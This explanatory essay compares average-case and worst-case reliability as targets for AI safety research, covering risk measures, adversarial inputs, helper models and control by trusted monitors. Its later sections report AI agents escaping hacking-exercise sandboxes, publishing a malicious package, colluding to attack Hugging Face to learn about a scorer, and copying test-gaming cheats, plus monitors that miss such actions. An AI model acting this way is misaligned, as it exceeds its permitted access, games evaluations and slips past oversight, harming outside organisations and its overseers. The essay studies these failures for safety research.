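# Worst-case and average-case reliability as targets for AI safety research

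## What average-case and worst-case reliability mean

Average-case reliability is how often an AI system succeeds on inputs drawn from a stated distribution, such as a test set or a month of ordinary use. Worst-case reliability is how badly the system can fail on any input in a stated set, including inputs chosen to make it fail. A system can do well on average and still fail badly in the worst case. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes software agents that matched human performance on average at finding a goal in a 3D maze but failed completely in some surprisingly simple mazes.

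The distinction matters in AI safety because some people argue that safety research should focus on the worst case. They say companies will improve typical performance anyway, because customers notice it, while catastrophe depends on a few rare or deliberately provoked failures, at least in high-stakes settings, where a single failure can do irreversible damage. Others dispute every step of this argument, partly because "reliability" can refer to half a dozen different quantities.

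### From the error rate to the maximum loss

Most of these quantities start from a distribution over tasks. Reliability engineers call it an operational profile: a probability for each task that the system might meet in practice. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) takes the idea over for language models and defines reliability in terms of the next n tasks from the profile. For a single task, one minus the reliability is the probability of failure, or the mean error rate:

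q = P(failure)

If a system fails each task with probability q, and failures are independent, its chance of completing n tasks without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. A system that fails on 1% of tasks therefore has only about a 37% chance of completing 100 in a row. The independence assumption doesn't hold for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools), because their later steps depend on what they did and remembered earlier.

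The error rate counts every failure the same. To count severity, give each task a loss L, which is zero for a success and grows with the damage done. The mean loss is then

E[L] = P(failure) × E[L | failure],

the probability of failing times the average damage when the system does fail. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, use a product of this form as a simple measure of an agent's risk, and add that severity in agents is often heavy-tailed, with mostly harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones. The danger from those few is tail risk: the risk from failures that are improbable but severe.

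Finance has two standard measures for the tail. The tail quantile, or value at risk, is the loss that the system stays within on a stated fraction β of tasks:

VaR(β) = the smallest a such that P(L ≤ a) ≥ β

With β = 0.99, it is the loss that 99% of tasks do not exceed. Conditional value at risk is the average loss over the remaining tasks, the worst 1%:

CVaR(β) = 1/(1 − β) × the integral of VaR(u) for u from β to 1

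Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed how to calculate value-at-risk, which is a quantile of the losses, and conditional value-at-risk together. They preferred the conditional version, partly because the quantile can rate a combination of two portfolios as riskier than the sum of their separate risks. A simpler objection for AI is that a quantile shows where the tail begins but not how far it extends. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) raises this objection for language models and favours the conditional version because of it. Both measures, like the mean, summarise the same distribution of losses, and *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) treats them this way.

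The maximum loss is a different sort of object. For a stated set S of inputs,

M(S) = the largest L(x) for any x in S.

There is no probability anywhere in this formula. An input counts in full whether it turns up every day or never.

If a system behaves randomly, we also have to decide what L(x) measures. A language model usually samples its answers, so the same prompt can succeed on one try and fail on the next. If L(x) is the loss from the worst answer the model could give, its maximum is nearly useless, because most such models give almost any string of words some tiny probability. It usually makes more sense to define L(x) as the average loss, or the probability of failure, over the model's possible answers to x, and then take the maximum over inputs. Kohli and colleagues present their maze results this way, with a failure probability that is low in most mazes and close to 1 in a few.

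### Two models and a million tasks

Suppose two models each handle the same million tasks. Model A fails on 1% of them, and each failure costs $10, for a total of $100,000. Model B fails on 0.1% of them at $10 each, for $10,000, but it also fails once at a cost of $10 million, which brings its total to $10.01 million.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 1% | 0.1001% |
| Mean loss per task | $0.10 | $10.01 |
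| 99% quantile | $0 | $0 |
| 99.99% quantile | $10 | $10 |
| Average loss over the worst 1% | $10 | $1,001 |
| Average loss over the worst 0.1% | $10 | about $10,010 |
| Maximum loss | $10 | $10 million |

B is about ten times better by error rate but a hundred times worse by severity-weighted loss. Every quantile up to the 99.9999% one misses B's disaster, because it happens in only one task in a million. Conditional value at risk includes it, though the example needs the "average of the worst share" definition given above. The 1999 formula assumes that losses vary smoothly. Here they take discrete values, and because B's 99% quantile is zero, the average of all losses at or above it would be the average over every task. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the measure to cases like this one.

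An average with the right weights counts catastrophes in proportion to their probability and severity. The mean loss is such an average, and it ranks the two models correctly. So anyone who wants safety research to target the worst case "rather than the average" needs a more specific objection than that averages mislead.

Two complaints about average-case measurement are good ones. The first is that benchmarks mostly report error rates. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish a harmless formatting error from the deletion of somebody's files. The second is that the mean loss, which would be the right number, is very hard to estimate. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 of B's million tasks at random and averages the losses. This estimate is unbiased but nearly worthless at that sample size, because the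 sample has only a 1% chance of including the $10 million failure. The other 99% of the time, the tester finds about ten failures at $10 each, estimates B's mean loss at one cent per task, and recommends B over A. If the sample does include the $10 million failure, the estimate is about $1,000 per task, which is a hundred times too high.

Badly chosen severity weights can mislead as much as having no weights. Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's safety as one minus the product of the probability of a violation and its expected severity. They rate severity at 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so the worst violation counts four times as much as the mildest, but in the example it costs a million times as much. If the $10 failures are rated low and the $10 million failure high, B scores 0.99975 and A scores 0.9975, so B looks safer again. To their credit, they keep the safety score out of their overall reliability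 average because they consider violations a tail phenomenon that averaging would hide.

Some catastrophes may be too severe to assign a finite loss. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argue in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that existential risks, which could permanently curtail humanity's potential, differ from ordinary risks because no number of them above zero is acceptable. If the loss is infinite, every system with any chance of causing the catastrophe has an infinite mean loss, so mean loss can't be used to rank those systems. They can still be ranked by the probability of the catastrophe, which is an error rate that counts only catastrophic failures.

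Hendrycks and Mazeika express probabilities of this kind as nines of reliability. For a success probability p, the number of nines is

k = −log₁₀(1 − p),

so that 90% success is one nine and 99.99% is four. Every extra nine cuts failures by a factor of ten. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, put it in terms of a million queries: three nines means 1,000 failures and five nines means 10. The scale is useful when ordinary percentages bunch up near 100. It also explains why Hendrycks and Mazeika expect no steep diminishing returns from work on existential risk. On the admittedly simple assumption that catastrophe strikes at a constant random rate, one more nine makes civilization's expected lifetime ten times longer.

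A number of nines is only as informative as the definition of failure behind it. Model A has two nines and model B has almost exactly three, but B has six if only the $10 million failure counts. Even with six nines, B is a hundred times more expensive to run than A.

### Worst over which inputs?

A model's error rate depends on the distribution of inputs, sometimes more than people expect. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models produced at least 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in response to short random prompts. They built the prompts from the numerical representations of words inside either the tested model or a small outside model, Qwen3-0.6B. Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 produced outputs this long for 54.5% of prompts built from its own representations and 0.93% of those built from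 Qwen's. Neither set of prompts resembles ordinary use, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the numbers as rates in deployment. They argue that changing the distribution changes the quantity being measured, so a model has no single failure rate independent of the distribution.

The everyday form of this problem is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system met in training or testing and those it meets in use. Even if the system stays the same, the shift can change how often each failure occurs, so a one-in-a-million failure in testing can become a daily one in use. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of stop signs, which a self-driving car may find tilted, half hidden or displayed on an LED panel. Sometimes the car should ignore the sign, because it is printed on a shirt or because a traffic officer is holding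 it upside down.

An adversary deliberately shifts the distribution so that it contains only inputs that make the system fail. Kim and colleagues tested a small model, gpt-oss-20b, on a family of word problems about juggling and found that about 82% of its failures came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. A tester who picks the fractions at random sees few failures, but someone who knows about 2/7 can use that fraction every time. An adversarial input is one that someone has chosen or constructed to make a system fail, and the classic examples come from image recognition. In one example from Kohli and colleagues, a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a three-toed sloth with more than 99% confidence. After a change of at most 0.0078 to each pixel, which a person can't see, the classifier labels it a race car, also with more than 99% confidence.

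In that example, the set S is every image within 0.0078 per pixel of the original photograph. Without some such limit, the maximum loss is uninformative. An adversary who could change the picture freely could replace it with a photograph of a real race car, making "race car" the right answer, or with static, which has no right answer. In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano addressed the same problem more generally. He proposed counting an episode as catastrophic only if the system made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible ones that it ought to have been able to handle. A comment under the post explains why some restriction of this kind is unavoidable. If the environment can do anything computable, and a judge looks only at outcomes, then some environment produces a catastrophe whatever the system does.

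For deliberate attacks, the set is usually defined by a threat model, which states what the adversary knows, what it may change and what resources it has. Much of the academic work has assumed an adversary who can only make small numerical changes to an input. Hendrycks and colleagues thought this too narrow. A malware writer only has to get the program past the detector, not make it look like a particular harmless program, and someone trying to evade a copyright filter can rotate the image. Some attackers can inspect the whole network, while others can only send it queries, and a defence that fails against the first group may work well enough against the second. The same system can therefore be robust in the worst case against one attacker and not against another.

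The maximum loss is hard to find even when the set of inputs is specified. Finding a bad input proves that the maximum is at least that bad, but failing to find one proves much less. Kohli and colleagues report that many models which had seemed robust against weak attacks scored essentially zero against stronger ones, which found bad inputs that the weak attacks had missed. Bounding the maximum from above requires certified robustness, a mathematical proof that the output stays acceptable for every input in the set.

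### Where the contrast came from

Computer scientists have long compared algorithms by their average and worst-case running times. In AI safety the contrast owes much to Christiano's 2016 post, which describes a learner that earns reward over a series of episodes and fails outright if any real episode is catastrophic. The post scores the learner separately on the probability of catastrophe and the reward if there is none. A month later Amodei, Olah, Christiano and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a widely read agenda for research on accidents in machine learning. By February 2018 Christiano was arguing that good average performance on the training distribution could not make powerful systems safe, and was placing some hope in adversarial training, which searches for inputs on which a model fails and trains the model on them. Christiano had also narrowed the aim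 to worst-case guarantees against malign failures, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal, and no longer thought it necessary or possible to rule out benign failures, in which a system is merely incompetent.

Kohli and colleagues, writing for DeepMind in 2019, used terms from software engineering. A bug is any behaviour that departs from the specification, a test set measures average-case performance, and robustness means acceptable performance even in the worst case. They included failures that arise naturally, without an attacker. Two years later, Hendrycks and colleagues put unpredictable long-tail events and deliberate attacks under separate headings within robustness, though they allowed that work on one might help with the other. The separation makes sense because an attacker, unlike a chance event, studies the defences and adjusts to them. Researchers still divide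 the subject this way. For example, the measures of Rabanser and colleagues cover natural variation and incidental faults but not adversaries.

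## Why a catastrophe can turn on rare or chosen inputs

A rare failure matters little if it does little damage and someone can retrain the system before it recurs many times. *Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) defines stakes as low when no handful of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over a long period counts. "Long" means much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The definition excludes a world in which AI systems could quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people, because retraining would come too late.

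In a low-stakes setting, developers can train on whatever decisions come up and don't have to anticipate the tricky ones. When the inputs change, the system performs badly for a while and then adapts, and the damage in the meantime is small. Christiano expresses the goal as a bound. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, T the number of decisions, and k the delay, counted in decisions, before training catches up with new data. Compared with a system that always acts as its operators intend, the total loss should be at most of the order of

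ρ × k × √T.

The bound grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero.

Suppose training lags 100 decisions behind, and ignore the bound's unspecified constant factor. If no failure can cost more than $10, as with model A in the earlier example, the bound for a million tasks is $1 million, or $1 per task. If a single failure can cost $10 million, as with model B, the bound is $1 trillion, which is too high to be reassuring. A setting is high-stakes when ρk, the damage a system can do before anyone retrains it, is large compared with everything at stake, which makes even one failure unacceptable, however good the average performance.

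Mathematicians can prove a bound of this form for simple (convex) training problems but not for neural networks. Christiano still expects something similar to hold for neural networks, mainly because whatever makes training imperfect would also limit the well-behaved comparison system.

AI can be unsafe even when the stakes of each decision are low. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI could do enormous harm there if people couldn't understand what each piece was for. Good average performance is enough only if the developers are averaging the right thing. Christiano divides the alignment problem roughly into low stakes and handling catastrophes. He started with the first, partly because he did not yet know how to formulate the second. He also expected a good objective to help later with worst-case methods,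 which search for bad behaviour and so need a definition of it. Someone can therefore accept that catastrophe depends on the worst case and still think that average-case problems should come first.

### Which failures need ruling out

Even for high-stakes settings, Christiano wanted worst-case guarantees only against malign failures, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal. Such failures consistently work against human interests, and he considered them an existential risk even without any other dangerous technology. In a benign failure, the system may behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs or do what an outside attacker wants. Christiano compared benign failures to security holes. They can be disastrous in a high-stakes situation, as human incompetence can, but they don't consistently work against human interests.

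Christiano also thought malign failures would be easier to rule out than benign ones. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, makes part of a network competent only if that part does something useful on the training data. A malign failure requires competence, so it has to use parts of the network that were already active during training, and the network must in some sense have been checking whether the conditions for misbehaving held. Researchers could therefore look for this checking while the network processes ordinary data. A benign failure, by contrast, might come from a part of the network that training hardly touched. Christiano illustrated malign failure with aliens who breed humans as mathematicians. The humans solve every problem they get, and the aliens would have to look inside their heads to discover that they work out of fear of death and would stop as soon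 as they saw a way to escape.

Christiano admitted that the boundary between incompetence and competent pursuit of the wrong thing is blurry. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants, then searches every possible plan for the one that best fits the prediction. If the prediction is slightly wrong, that error is only incompetence, but the search turns it into competent pursuit of the wrong thing. He hoped that designing systems to accept correction, rather than to find the best plan, would sharpen the distinction, but he called this hope highly speculative.

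If the distinction holds up, much of the classic evidence about adversarial inputs is less relevant to catastrophe than it seems. A classifier that mistakes a sloth for a race car is failing benignly. Its mistake is catastrophic only if the classifier controls something dangerous, which developers can sometimes prevent. The harder case, covered in the argument about helper models below, is a benign failure in one AI system that allows a malign failure in another.

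### Volume, search and optimisation

A failure can be rare on each use and still be nearly certain to happen eventually. If p, the probability of failure on each use, is 10⁻⁶ and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

If a system's probability of failure on each use, p, is one in a million, the chance of at least one failure in three million uses is 95%. Keeping that chance at 1% over a million uses requires a p of about 10⁻⁸, or eight nines of reliability, and every tenfold increase in use requires one more nine. Testers can't easily estimate a p this small, because an ordinary test probably won't contain a single failure. The calculation applies to any failure, including a misplaced comma, so it is relevant to catastrophe only if some of the one-in-a-million failures are catastrophic.

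An adversary can search for inputs that make a system fail instead of waiting for them to come up by chance. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (Gleave and McLean, 2023) describes an attack by Gleave's research group on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. The group trained a second program to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo. The second program won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. KataGo normally gets stronger by looking ahead through possible moves, and it is already well beyond human level when it examines 2,048 positions. The group's best attack still won 76% of games when KataGo examined 10 million. One of the researchers learned the attack's strategy and, after a few games of trial and error, could often beat Leela Zero, another strong Go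 program, by hand. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents didn't reveal this weakness, because ordinary opponents don't play that way.

The third route involves no attacker. Many developers train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is trained to get high predicted ratings. Wherever the reward model overrates a bad answer, training pushes the first model towards that answer. Gleave and McLean point out that the "adversary" can be a fairly stupid optimisation process. They report that reward models for language still give high scores to some gibberish, even when developers keep updating them. For this reason, they say, developers penalise the first model for straying too far from its original behaviour.

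The strength of that penalty determines how far a rare error spreads. Suppose the penalty is β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much the distribution of answers has changed. In the ideal outcome of training, each answer's new probability is proportional to

old probability × exp(score / β).

Suppose the original model gives a certain worthless answer one time in a million, and the reward model scores that answer above all the others, which have equal scores. If its score is 7β higher, the trained model gives it about 0.1% of the time. If its score is 14β higher, the trained model gives it about 55% of the time. Training raises p itself here, whereas in the volume calculation p stays fixed while n grows.

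### Proposals that rely on a helper model

Gleave and McLean extend this argument to the AI systems that most alignment proposals use to train or check a powerful AI system. They call the powerful system the main system and the others helpers, and they worry more about the helpers. A main system that has the right goals but is open to attack might not be dangerous, especially if it can fix its own weaknesses. But a helper with exploitable weaknesses could leave the main system with the wrong goals.

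The risk depends on how able the main system is to exploit the helper and how much training or circumstances push it to do so. Gleave and McLean give these ratings, which they describe as subjective:

| Proposal | Ability to exploit helper | Incentive to exploit helper | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate between AI systems | Medium | High | High |
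| Imitation of human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Reinforcement learning is risky because it trains the main system to increase the helper's score. Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone, has the same problem. Imitation is safer because the main system only has to match a fixed set of examples, but it limits performance to about human level.

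Iterated distillation and amplification is meant to overcome that limit. A model that imitates people answers harder questions by asking copies of itself sub-questions, and a new model then learns to imitate the whole system. The model has an incentive to avoid sub-questions that would make its copies fail. But it can also predict their weaknesses well, and one corrupted answer could spread through the rest of the tree of questions.

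Auditing tools, which inspect or test the main system, look safe if developers use them only once, at the end. Gleave and McLean doubt that developers would stick to this. A company that has spent heavily on a model won't discard it after one failed check. It will adjust the training and try again, and each attempt gives the main system another chance to pass by fooling the tool.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected to the part about reward models. He argued that developers can keep collecting human ratings during training. If the model starts to exploit an error in the reward model, the bad answers appear among those that people rate, and the ratings are used to correct the reward model. The reward model therefore only has to be right about the sort of answers the model currently gives, not about every possible input. On this view, poor robustness lowers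 sample efficiency, because training needs more human ratings, but sample efficiency has been improving as models grow. Greenblatt also thought that a model which had learned to exploit a faulty reward model would mostly just be less useful. Companies would notice this early and have commercial reasons to fix it, whereas limited liability means they would never have to pay the full cost of a catastrophe.

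Gleave agreed up to a point, but thought that if people have to correct most exploits one at a time, the number of ratings needed might grow exponentially, which would leave little reason to use a reward model. Explicit adversarial training had improved robustness without removing the weaknesses, and he saw no reason why the adversarial training that happens incidentally during human feedback should do better. He expected problems when developers train models to do things that no human can do, because that would take many more training steps than drawing out abilities a model already has, and human raters might not keep up. He also worried that once training has rewarded some bad behaviour, later corrections might teach the model to hide it better instead of removing it.

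Both sides assume that human raters can tell good answers from bad. Gleave and McLean mention a robot that fooled its raters by learning to look as if it was grasping an object when it wasn't. More ratings from the same people would only reinforce this behavior.

Gleave suggested measuring part of the disagreement by training a model against the current reward model, collecting human ratings of the result, and then resetting the model to its earlier state before training it again with the corrected reward model. The reset should avoid building on behaviour that the reward model had wrongly rewarded. The slowdown compared with ordinary training would indicate how much efficiency is lost to weak robustness.

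Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood, rejected Gleave and McLean's argument because it concerns low-stakes settings, where he agreed with Greenblatt that robustness isn't very important. But he thought robustness did matter when a developer uses a weaker, trusted model to review each action of a powerful model it doesn't trust. If the powerful model were scheming against the developer, it could try to trick the reviewer into approving something disastrous. One mistaken approval may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and no later round of ratings can undo it. Unlike a human attacking a public chatbot, though, the scheming model may get very few tries, because the developer can notice failed attempts and shut it down.

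I'd put the dividing line where Shlegeris does.

The helper argument is strong when the helper has to approve irreversible actions, but much weaker when it supplies a training score that people can keep correcting.

### How rare were the failures of 2026?

Two sets of incidents in 2026 help test whether serious harm comes from rare behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. In each exercise, a model had to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, on a target machine. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen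 outside machines installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

These failures were extremely rare as a share of everything the models did. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found only these four incidents, involving seven runs. That is about one run in 70 million, or nearly eight nines of reliability. But many of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking. An earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three of the incidents, involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500.

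Anthropic then re-created the situation in simulation, with a faulty exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so 31% and 33% of the time.

The 82% is probably too high an estimate for a real exercise of this kind. Anthropic used an automated tester that tried to provoke bad behaviour, and every model that did something severely harmful had correctly concluded that some part of the situation was fake. Other evidence still suggests that the behaviour was common once the situation arose. Four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 mistook the same real company for the fictional target. An unreleased research model did stop its attack when it recognised a real company's name, but stopping was unusual. When Anthropic replayed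 the transcript from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

The probability of a failure is the probability that a situation arises times the probability that the model fails in it. In Anthropic's incidents, the situation was very rare, but the model usually failed in it. Anthropic acknowledged that it had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real. Random sampling from all of Claude's activity would have needed tens of millions of transcripts to find the problem. A tester who had thought of the situation could have found the problem in an afternoon, since at an 82% failure rate the chance of three clean runs in a row is under 1%. This is a reason to search for bad situations rather than measure averages more precisely, as advocates of worst-case research recommend. It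 is not a reason to treat the failure as a freak event in an otherwise reliable model.

These failures are also hard to classify as benign or malign. The models were competent and persistent, but Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned exercise. Confusion about the surroundings doesn't fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour either. Anthropic ran replays in which it added evidence that the internet was real just as the model was about to commit to the PyPI plan. This raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. A blunt statement that the host was on the public internet did stop the model from uploading the package by the original route.

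One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of them. Shlegeris worried about this kind of helper failure, and here it happened without any sign that the model was trying to fool the monitor.

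The other incident involved many more agents. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which they try to exploit specified weaknesses in software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructed what followed. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a message board. About 700, at most a few per cent of those launched, joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But among the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined. METR found that they recognised the attack was outside their task.

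The trigger wasn't especially rare either. According to METR, the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given a task that was unintentionally impossible. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the investigation cited an estimate that 30–40% of ExploitGym's target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also concluded that seemingly impossible tasks appeared to have motivated the cheating.

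The attack resembles the optimisation route described above, except that the agents looked for the evaluator's errors deliberately. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. They held back because they thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, though OpenAI hadn't implemented such a check. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer.

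It is uncertain how far this generalises to other models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the main model as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators could not query the prototype, so they could not measure how often it misbehaved in the same situation. Anthropic built a simplified version of the attack, and none of the eight production models it tested carried it out. Anthropic also tested a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained on tasks that encourage cheating, and that version carried out the attack in 38% of runs.

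### When copies fail together

The volume calculation assumed that failures are independent, but the failures in the Hugging Face attack were far from independent. Dependence doesn't change the expected number of failures, but it does change the probability of many failures at once. Suppose a million uses each have a failure probability of p = 10⁻⁶. If failures are independent, the expected number is one, and a thousand failures at once is practically impossible. If all the uses share a single hidden weakness, so that they either all succeed or all fail, the expected number is still one, but there is a one-in-a-million chance of a million simultaneous failures. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano raises the possibility of many AI systems failing at the same time.

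Copies of a model share their weaknesses from the start, and they can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) showed this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating in a way their instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work and 94% of those that could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the team's shared record.

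If 16 agents each cheated 7% of the time, independently of one another, about one would cheat on average, and the chance of at least one cheating would be 69%. If that first cheat is accepted into the record and shown to every agent, most of the team may copy it in the next round. This spread can't be predicted from the agents' individual failure rate alone.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and no record marked anything as accepted. One agent in each network was set up to cheat every time. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Rejecting a cheat didn't reliably stop it from spreading. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better, holding cheating in the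 networks to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings.

Some of the dependence came from shared instructions rather than imitation. Lone agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions included a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Agents in teams cheated in 4 of 68 cases when they had an empty record and no such sentence. A developer who gives every copy the same sentence changes the failure rate of all of them.

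The effect did not always appear. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. On a second problem in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so the results don't show how often such a chain would start by itself in ordinary work.

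Dependence between failures also undermines safety checks that rely on redundancy. If three monitors each miss 1% of dangerous actions, and their misses are independent, all three will miss only one action in a million. But three copies of one monitor may all miss the same 1%. METR's own investigation had a related problem, because it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and that model had taken part in the attack.

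Shared failures can turn a low-stakes setting into a high-stakes one. Christiano's ρk covers all the damage AI systems can do before retraining corrects them, and many small harms can add up to a large one if thousands of copies make the same mistake in that time. On 11 July, hundreds of agents turned to attacking Hugging Face within hours of seeing a working exploit on the message board. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

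## Which kinds of reliability companies have reason to pay for

Even if catastrophe depends on rare or deliberately provoked failures, safety researchers may not need to work on them, because companies might fix them anyway. The case for worst-case research therefore includes an argument about what would happen without it:

1. Research is worth the difference it makes to what would have happened anyway.
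2. Customers notice typical performance and pay for it, so companies will improve it with or without safety researchers.
3. Customers seldom see the worst failures in advance, and companies don't bear their full cost afterwards, so companies spend too little on preventing them.
4. People whose aim is safety therefore add most by working on the worst failures.

Few people dispute the opening principle. The claims about companies are empirical and are true of only some rare failures. The conclusion also holds only if outside researchers can make progress, and a problem may be neglected because it is hopeless.

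### Safety gains that would have come anyway

Hendrycks and Mazeika apply similar reasoning to individual research projects. Safety often improves by default, and they want safety research to improve it by more than that. For example, pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of data before developers adapt it to a task, makes models both more accurate and more robust. A researcher who raises a safety score may therefore have done little more than build a more capable model.

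They call this side effect a capabilities externality, meaning a gain in general capability from work meant to improve safety. They regard the effect of capability on safety as mixed, because a more capable model can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage. They want safety researchers to pursue differential safety progress, which improves safety more than it improves general capability.

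Suppose a new training method raises a model's robustness score from 40 to 50 and its accuracy on ordinary tasks from 70 to 75. If other models with an accuracy of 75 typically score 48 on robustness, only 2 of the 10 points are a differential gain. The other 8 would have come anyway with ordinary improvements in accuracy. For this reason, Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring both quantities. Their example is anomaly detection, or recognising inputs unlike those seen in training. Anomaly detection scores rise with accuracy across ordinary image classifiers, but researchers have also found ways to raise them without much effect on accuracy.

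A safety project that does nothing to advance capabilities can still make little difference. If a company would have developed the same defence six months later, publishing it now gains only six months of protection. A project can also be worth doing even though it improves capabilities, if the safety gain is large and nobody else would have produced it. So a researcher choosing a project needs to know how it affects capabilities and who else would do the work.

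### How crowded is robustness research?

In a post from their *Pragmatic AI Safety* series, Hendrycks and Woodside (2022) rated areas of safety research from one to three dots on importance, neglectedness and tractability. Some of their ratings were:

| Area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Finding hidden triggers for bad behaviour | 3 | 2 | 2 |
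| Honesty | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Discouraging models from seeking power | 3 | 3 | 2 |

They gave adversarial robustness the top rating for importance because they thought safe superintelligence would need very high reliability. But they acknowledged that many researchers already worked on it, while only a handful worked on power-seeking. By these ratings alone, an extra researcher would add more by working on honesty or power-seeking than on adversarial robustness, the problem most closely associated with the worst case.

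The rating is a single dot for the whole field, so it hides a good deal of variation. Hendrycks and Woodside thought that academics rarely studied the robustness of large systems because they lacked the computing power. They also considered some threat models underexplored, such as attackers with large budgets or methods that the defender hasn't foreseen. These are arguably the parts of the field most relevant to catastrophe. The rating is also four years old, and the big laboratories, which do have the computing power, have since built safeguards against misuse of their own models.

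Hendrycks and Woodside wrote in their post that adversarial training dramatically reduced the accuracy of image recognition on ordinary pictures. A company whose customers pay for that accuracy has a reason not to use it. With text, however, they wrote that training on adversarial examples written by people seemed to improve general capability, so a company might do it without thinking about safety.

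Andrew Critch (2020) rated ten research areas, including robustness to distribution shift, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. He gave robustness 1 out of 10 for helpfulness in preventing an existential catastrophe, the joint lowest score. He rated its neglect at 5 out of 10 for 2015 and 3 for 2020, and forecast 1 for 2030. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, got 8 for helpfulness and 6 for neglect in 2020. Critch called the scores entirely subjective. His neglect scores also measure something different from Hendrycks and Woodside's dots, because he defined neglect by a field's technical progress relative to what it needed, not by how many people worked in it.

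Critch scored neglect low because even short-sighted technology companies work on the problem, since they can't sell products that break whenever their surroundings change. Critch made a partial exception for reinforcement learning, where robustness had received less attention.

This judgment supports the view that companies will look after their own products, but it makes it harder to say where their interest in reliability ends. A system can do well on its test set and still fail under distribution shift, so companies evidently pay for more than a good test score. They do so because customers run into these failures in ordinary use. Neither set of ratings shows what companies would do about a failure that no customer has encountered yet.

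### Losses larger than the company

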